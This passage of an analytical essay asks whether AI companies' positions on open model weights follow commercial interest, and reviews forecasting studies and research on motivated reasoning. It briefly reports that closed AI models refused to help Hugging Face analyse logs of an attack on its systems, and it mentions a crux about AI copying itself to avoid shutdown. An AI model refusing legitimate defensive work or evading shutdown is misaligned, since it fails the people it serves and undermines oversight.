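The three closed developers matter more to this test than the rest of the list. We can infer little about Nvidia's motives from its signature, because it would have signed whether it cared about profits or thought open weights made the world safer. The same is true of most other signatories. Only signatures from companies that stood to lose from open models could be evidence of a motive besides commercial interest, and two of the three closed developers signed. Amazon is a less clear case because it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026),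 but also rents out the computers that open models run on.

Someone who believes in the interest theory can look for a different interest. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer, since it had already had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. This is plausible, but Anthropic had more reason for the same fear, because the government had forced its best models offline for nearly three weeks, and Anthropic still didn't sign. OpenAI may also have signed because it had nothing to lose, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model.

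Anthropic's position is hard to explain as simple self-interest. In the company's reply, Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but he opposes it anyway. A cynic could answer that publicly calling for a ban would have done Anthropic more harm, through lost goodwill, than good, and that Amodei's alternatives would also hurt its Chinese rivals by limiting their access to chips and their chances to distil American models. An anonymous source told Axios about private proposals for a ban but didn't name a company. If the source was describing Anthropic, the company's public position would be much weaker evidence against self-interest.

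The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to drop two limits on military use. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have avoided this, but the blacklisting doesn't settle whether commercial interest explains Anthropic's positions either. *Anthropic's lonely island* argues that the same caution and refusal to bend helped the company take the lead. If customers pay for a reputation for caution, a company acting on principle and one seeking profit will behave the same way most of the time.

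### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI has changed its practice on openness more than once, and litigation has made some of its private reasoning public.

In 2016 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, not that OpenAI had to share the science (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product to protect. It announced its profit-making arm in March 2019, according to its own timeline. In this case the plan to become less open came before the business that benefited from it, although Sutskever may have foreseen that business.

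By 2022 OpenAI had closed models to sell, and its leaders were discussing an open one. In a 1 October email reproduced by Willison (2026), Sam Altman told the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before its rival Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes texts from that year in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI wasn't going far enough to hurt Stability. Mira Murati, another executive, wanted to get the technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she also wrote that rushing out a model just because Stability was about to release one would not fit her motivations at all.

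OpenAI didn't publish such a model for almost three years. On 31 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, Altman announced that one was coming, which Fortune (2025) called an apparent about-face. The stated reason was customer demand. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. When the model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August, Altman said the aim was to get AI to as many people as possible and to enable new research (Fortune, 2025).

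In July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that open release risked making AI "ungovernable" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). He also said he might be fine with open release at Kimi K3's level of marginal risk. OpenAI signed the letter about a week later.

Commercial interest can explain each of these steps, but only after the fact, and the same interest has to explain both secrecy and openness. Staying closed protected OpenAI's lead, an open model would have hurt Stability, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in response to DeepSeek. Someone who knew in 2022 only that OpenAI sold closed models would have predicted that it would oppose open ones, and would have been wrong about what its leaders wanted. The emails are better evidence than the business model because they record an actual motive.

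OpenAI's behaviour has also been more consistent than its statements. The model Altman proposed releasing in 2022 would have been weaker than the company's best, since OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to its board that summer. Publishing older capabilities while keeping the newest closed would suit a company that feared releasing something dangerous as well as one that wanted to protect its lead.

### Meta's changes of position

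In a July 2024 letter defending open release, Mark Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's commercial interest. He wrote that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its revenue. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

Meta was among the first 25 signatories of the 2026 letter, but by that September it also had its closed model, Muse Spark.

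The change fits Zuckerberg's earlier statement that Meta would hold a model back if release seemed irresponsible, but it also fits a commercial motive, since Meta now had a product to protect. If danger was the reason, Meta should be able to name the ability that made release irresponsible, and it should keep any model with that ability closed even if publishing it would hurt a competitor. If business was the reason, Meta would probably publish any model it didn't need for its own products, whatever safety tests found.

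### People with nothing to sell

Commercial interest doesn't easily explain the views of Stallman, who set out his principles in the 1980s, long before anyone could make money from a language model, or the work of volunteers who improve open software. Nor does it easily explain the position of Alexander, who fears an AI takeover but won't campaign against open weights. If safety advocates were protecting the revenue of closed developers, more of them would presumably demand a ban. AISI needs open weights for some of its work, yet it publishes measurements of how well open models can hack.

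Some employees of the frontier companies seem to have acted against their own commercial interest by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison discusses alongside the industry's letter. Many signers probably own shares in their employers, and such holdings can be very large. Heath reports that Sutskever's vested shares in OpenAI were worth $4 billion in November 2023. But slowing down together hurts a company much less than slowing down alone, and could preserve the leaders' advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale documents, concludes that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

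Counting other things as interests could save the theory, but a broad enough definition would make it impossible to disprove. A safety researcher's grants may depend on people taking the danger seriously, and a hobbyist enjoys having free models to play with. Artzi broadens the definition somewhat by including academics, whose interest is mostly in being able to do their work. If reputation, friendship and pleasure count as well, nobody is disinterested, and any behaviour would fit the theory.

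People's beliefs can also determine their financial interests. Someone who thinks open models are a public good is more likely to found a company like Hugging Face or take a job there, while someone who thinks they are dangerous may prefer a closed developer. People's views would then match their financial interests even if no one had changed their mind for money. To tell which came first, we would have to know what they thought before they took the job.

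### Motives and reasons

A motive explains why someone holds or promotes a view, but it isn't a reason to think the view is true or false. Altman's 2022 email shows that he had a commercial motive for releasing a small model, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether criminals could have done much harm with it.

Hugging Face has a commercial motive for saying that defenders need open models, but its experience also supports the claim. Axios reported that when the company tried to analyse the logs of the attack on its systems, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The incident is a reason to think that closed models sometimes fail defenders, regardless of Hugging Face's commercial interest, but it isn't enough to show that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do overall.

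In its assessment of Anthropic's position, Mishcon de Reya finds the company's worries about hacking credible and also notes that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Neither point is evidence against the other.

Sometimes a commercial interest is also one of the reasons for a position. Replit's president told Forlini that Chinese models could put downward pressure on prices, which everyone in the industry would welcome because AI costs so much. He has an obvious interest in lower prices, but so do Replit's customers, and even Ana counts cheaper software as a benefit of release.

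### Correcting for an interested source

A source's commercial interest should affect how much weight a reader gives to its claims when outsiders can't check them. In the example of the rival company's report, Ben could reasonably give such a claim little weight, but readers can often do better than ignore it.

Suppose a closed developer says that releasing a model would add a 1.2% chance of catastrophe, and a chip maker says 0.05%. A reader suspects that each company has skewed its estimate to suit its interests, so that the developer's is up to ten times too high and the chip maker's up to ten times too low. The true probability would then be between 0.12% and 1.2% based on the developer's estimate, and between 0.05% and 0.5% based on the chip maker's. If the reader is right about both, it must be between 0.12% and 0.5%, a narrower range than either estimate gives alone.

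| | Break-even probability | Verdict if p is between 0.12% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.015% | Withhold |
| Ana | 0.15% | Depends on p |
| Ben | 0.35% | Depends on p |
| Carla | 1.8% | Release |

Dev and Carla can decide from biased sources alone, but Ana and Ben need an independent test. Ana therefore has good reason to argue about who paid for an estimate, while Carla would mostly be wasting her time.

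This correction works only if the reader knows which way each source is biased, and that can depend on the audience. A closed developer may want regulators to worry about open models while it reassures investors about its own. Anthropic warns in its share-sale documents that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list risks in such documents partly because investors can sue over omissions. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down quite a lot. A reader who assumed that Anthropic always exaggerates the danger would correct these documents in the wrong direction.

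Anthropic's legal form doesn't remove the difficulty. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the general voting power through a special share that pays them nothing. This limits how far outside investors can push the company towards profit, but the founders could still do so themselves.

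A source with a commercial interest can also mislead without publishing anything false. If a closed developer runs ten honest studies of a harmless open model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one gives an alarming result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company could publish that study and leave the other nine unpublished. A developer of open models could do the same with reassuring results about a dangerous one. Checking the published study for errors wouldn't reveal the problem. Readers would need to know how many studies the company had started, which it could show by registering each one publicly before running it.

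## What happened when people were shown better estimates

The swap test assumes that Ana could accept Ben's estimate and then vote accordingly. Real people may distrust a new estimate, or accept it and vote as before. Nobody seems to have shown new evidence to openness and safety advocates and then recorded what each group thought about open weights. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest when it surveyed people about the Active Site laboratory trial before and after they learned its results.

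### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues recruited 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. All 77 predicted what share of the beginners would complete the trial's three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
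| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people overestimated both the beginners and the AI. The virology experts were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. But there were only 17 of them, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

The participants also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

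This change is small given how surprising the result was, but it may be reasonable. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and a trial with beginners has little bearing on accidents. Models will also improve before 2028. The participants expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

Their answers about imaginary future trials suggest roughly how much their estimates of the outbreak risk should have changed. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of beginners with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Learning that the success rate was 5% and not 27% should therefore have cut the median estimate by more than half, but it fell by only a third. The comparison is rough because the imaginary trials used newer models.

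Estimates about future trials also varied much less in the second round than in the first. By then, participants had seen both the trial results and each other's forecasts, and either could have reduced the spread. Someone who had said 0.005% and then learned that the median was 0.3% had a good reason to move up, regardless of the trial results. Parry and colleagues had no comparison group that saw only the results or only the forecasts, so we can't separate the two effects.

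The survey also differs from the dispute over open weights in its participants and questions. Parry and colleagues chose people for their forecasting record or knowledge of biology, not for being openness or safety advocates. An advocate who has signed a letter or raised money for a cause has more to lose by changing position. The participants gave probabilities, so we don't know whether any of them changed their mind about a policy.

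### What the new estimates would do to a verdict

We can get some idea by comparing the forecasts with the break-even probabilities of the four people in the earlier examples. Dev favours release if the added risk is below 0.015%, Ana if it is below 0.15%, Ben below 0.35% and Carla below 1.8%. Before the trial results came out, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, and all the break-even probabilities but Carla's fall within it.

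The forecasts were for all outbreaks that humans cause, and a single release would account for only part of that risk. Parry and colleagues didn't ask how large a part. The table shows who would favour release if it accounted for all of the risk (an extreme assumption) and if it accounted for a tenth. The "most accurate" group is the 15 people who had predicted the trial best.

| Outbreak forecast | If release accounts for all of it | If release accounts for a tenth |
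|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (bottom of middle half, before) | All four | All four |
| 1% (top of middle half, before) | Carla | Carla, Ben and Ana |
| 0.3% (median, before) | Carla and Ben | Carla, Ben and Ana |
| 0.2% (median, after) | Carla and Ben | Carla, Ben and Ana |
| 0.18% (most accurate, before) | Carla and Ben | Carla, Ben and Ana |
| 0.10% (most accurate, after) | Carla, Ben and Ana | All four |

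The initial disagreement was wide enough to reverse three of the four verdicts in the first column. The median's fall from 0.3% to 0.2% reverses none, because both values lie between Ana's break-even probability and Ben's. The most accurate group's median fell slightly less, from 0.18% to 0.10%, but that drop would change Ana's vote in one column and Dev's in the other.

Parry and colleagues could have detected such changes by also asking each person in the first round how much added risk would make them oppose releasing a model. They could then have counted the people whose risk estimates crossed their own threshold.

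### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already run a more intensive study in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed about AI as a whole. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, thought this very unlikely.

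The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes.

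| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this overstates what the discussions achieved. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Those three would presumably have lowered their estimates without the project.

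Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement in their estimates. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely various events were by 2030, and how each event would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. They used the answers to calculate how far apart two people should expect their estimates to be once they knew whether an event had happened.

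One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents stood 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow that gap by about 5%, to 21.5 points.

That average can hide a large change in one person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. A sceptic who starts at 1% might have a crux of similar strength, with a one-in-five chance of going up to 3.4%. But the two groups mostly had different cruxes, so a study that changed one group's estimates would often leave the other's unchanged. The worried participants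 cared about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI that actually tried to gain power.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The median estimates were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

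The disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. These are beliefs about how the world works, not values, but no eight-week experiment could settle them. Disagreements about probabilities can therefore last as long as disagreements about values.

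One sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing that many people by 2100 at 1%, and the median worried participant put it at 32%. Someone whose break-even probability is well below 1% could want the same policy on open weights at either estimate, even after two months of arguing about which is right.

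This project does not rule out that evidence about open weights can change minds. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because of their strong disagreement, and asked them about a catastrophe that nobody can check until it is too late. They gave participants arguments, whereas the later survey gave people the result of an experiment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations, found that these projects rarely produced a clear winner but more often helped both sides understand the problem better. That is encouraging, although the sample did not include scholars who gave up halfway.

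For both groups in the project, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information. If so, an openness advocate might learn more from one respected ally who had become worried than from a closed developer's report.

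### How research can prolong a dispute

Research can also make a controversy worse. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that complicated problems have an "excess of objectivity". Scientists discover so many sound facts that each side can build an honest case from the ones that suit it.

Both sides can already cite the Active Site trial. An openness advocate can say that beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than beginners without it. A safety advocate can reply that the AI group did better on all but one of the smaller steps, and that Rodriguez and colleagues traced some of the failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give. Both accounts are accurate. A second trial would answer some of the open questions and give both sides new facts to cite.

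Sarewitz's most detailed example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the American government planned to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depended on how fast water moved through the rock. For over a decade, research suggested a rate between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year, slow enough to meet the safety standard. Under pressure from critics, the Department of Energy dug a tunnel and tested the rock directly. It found traces of atmospheric nuclear tests 300 metres down, so some water had got there in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated a rate between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to repeat the measurements gave inconsistent results, and twenty years of research left people less certain than before.

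This supports Sarewitz's point that research may not bring agreement. But the earlier agreement was worth little, because it came mostly from scientists working for the department that wanted to build the site. The tunnel prolonged the dispute by exposing a probable mistake. If a new trial found that AI helps beginners much more than the first trial suggested, it would also prolong the argument about open weights, but people would be better off knowing the result.

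Sarewitz has another explanation that fits the dispute over open weights well. People may argue about risk because the rules leave them nothing else to argue about. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country could restrict genetically modified food only on scientific evidence of danger. Yet in many European countries, most people said they wouldn't buy such food even if it was safe, cheaper and good for the environment. They disliked the power of multinational companies and worried about the effect on farming. These objections didn't count under the trade rules, so the public argument was about safety.

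If governments will restrict open models only when tests show danger, someone who objects that the public never consented to the risk will have to argue about biological uplift. So will someone who thinks people should own their tools, if developers have to pass a safety test before release. The two may then attack each other's studies for years without either caring much about the answer.

Sarewitz therefore wants people to argue about values first. During a "quiet period", anyone who made a scientific claim in public would also have to state their values and interests. His model for ending a dispute without settling the facts is the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 certified votes, while more than 175,000 ballots went uncounted because they seemed to show no choice or more than one. In an unofficial recount, either candidate could have won, depending on which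 ballots one accepted. The Supreme Court ended the matter after 36 days, and most people accepted the result. Such a procedure is less reassuring for decisions about releasing a model's weights, because nobody can reverse a release, whereas voters could choose again four years later.

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on ‘‘How science makes environmental controversies worse’’*, object that Sarewitz shows how values influence science and then proposes to separate the two again. They have a point, because whoever designs a trial must decide whether to test beginners or trained biologists, and that depends partly on which danger seems most important. A rough separation is still useful. Before he sees a study, Ben can say how much risk he would accept, even if the study isn't perfectly neutral.

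Sarewitz also mentions a case that went better, the 1980s agreement between governments to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The science was comparatively simple because one group of chemicals caused most of the damage. Diplomats favoured cuts before scientists had answered the main questions, and the manufacturer DuPont had invented substitutes. Evidence is easier to accept when acting on it doesn't require giving up much, so the closest equivalent for open weights might be a way to filter dangerous biology out of training data with few drawbacks.

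### Reading the evidence to suit one's side

Even a clear result helps only if people read it correctly. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a made-up example of the kind of problem psychologists use to test whether people do.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The table favours gun control, since crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the cities without it. At first glance, gun control seems to increase crime, because crime rose in 223 cities with gun control, many more than the 75 where it fell or the 107 cities without gun control where it rose.

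In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave problems like this to 1,111 American adults. Some saw a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others saw the same numbers in a table about a skin cream. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the correct answer about the handgun ban was sometimes welcome to conservatives and sometimes to liberals.

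Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Among the tenth who were best with numbers, about 75% answered correctly about the skin cream, but only 57% did about guns. Skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were bad with them. Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled people accept the obvious answer when they like it, and do the calculation only when they don't.

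This would make the dispute over open weights harder to settle, because most of the people who read studies of biological uplift are good with numbers. But later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the finding that numerical skill increases bias. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large representative sample of Americans on five political issues. People still did better when the correct answer suited their side, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found bias, but its evidence on whether skill makes it worse was inconclusive.

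The bias seems to be real, and there may be a simple way to reduce it. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave participants a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Adding percentages to the table reduced the bias substantially, while explaining how to do the calculation reduced it only slightly. Researchers who study uplift could therefore help by reporting percentages as well as odds ratios, which even specialists have misread.

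These experiments test whether people understand a table, not whether they believe it or change their vote. It is also unclear how far the results apply to open weights, an issue that doesn't divide people neatly by party. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become signals of group loyalty. Public letters and accusations of bad faith could make biological uplift one of those questions, and even a well-presented study would then have less effect.

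### Whether estimates can come in time

Even if people would accept a good estimate and act on it, somebody would still have to produce it before the decision. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, discusses the practical difficulties in a post for METR.

The main constraint is skilled people, not money. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, but it cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions for AI models. A more precise trial would need more participants. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

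Producing results quickly enough is harder. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, days before the end. By the time the results came out in 2026, the leading companies had already replaced the models they described.

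Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests that companies can give to every model. The trials might also warn people about open models, which tend to match closed ones some months later, but only if the results are published before then. If an experienced team could finish a trial and publish the results in three months, results for a closed model would come three months after its release if it came out just before a trial began, and nine months after if it came out just too late to be included. If open models are three months behind, as Raschka found for general ability, almost every result would come after they had caught up. If they are seven months behind, about two thirds would come before. The gap for laboratory biology could be different from both.

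Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. With open weights, the evidence has to come before the release.

A developer could arrange this by offering a model through its own service, running a trial, and publishing the weights only if the result was good. In the earlier example about waiting for evidence, a year's delay removed 3 of the 35 points in favour of release, so at the same rate a three-month delay would remove less than one. Even Ben might agree to that, but a developer might refuse because a rival could overtake its model in the meantime. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3 within about two weeks of unveiling it, which is too short for any such trial.

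A trial before release could also miss what people later learn to do with the model. Righetti notes that 40% of the participants who had AI never uploaded a picture, although the models could have used pictures to help with failed experiments. Outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Any developer can repeat the trial when such tools appear, but only the developer of a closed model can do much about the result.

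Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Developers of open models need to act even earlier, because the safeguard that has best withstood tampering is filtering the training data, which has to happen before training begins. If a trial later found that a model trained on unfiltered data was dangerous, the developer could still withhold the weights or pay to train the model again.
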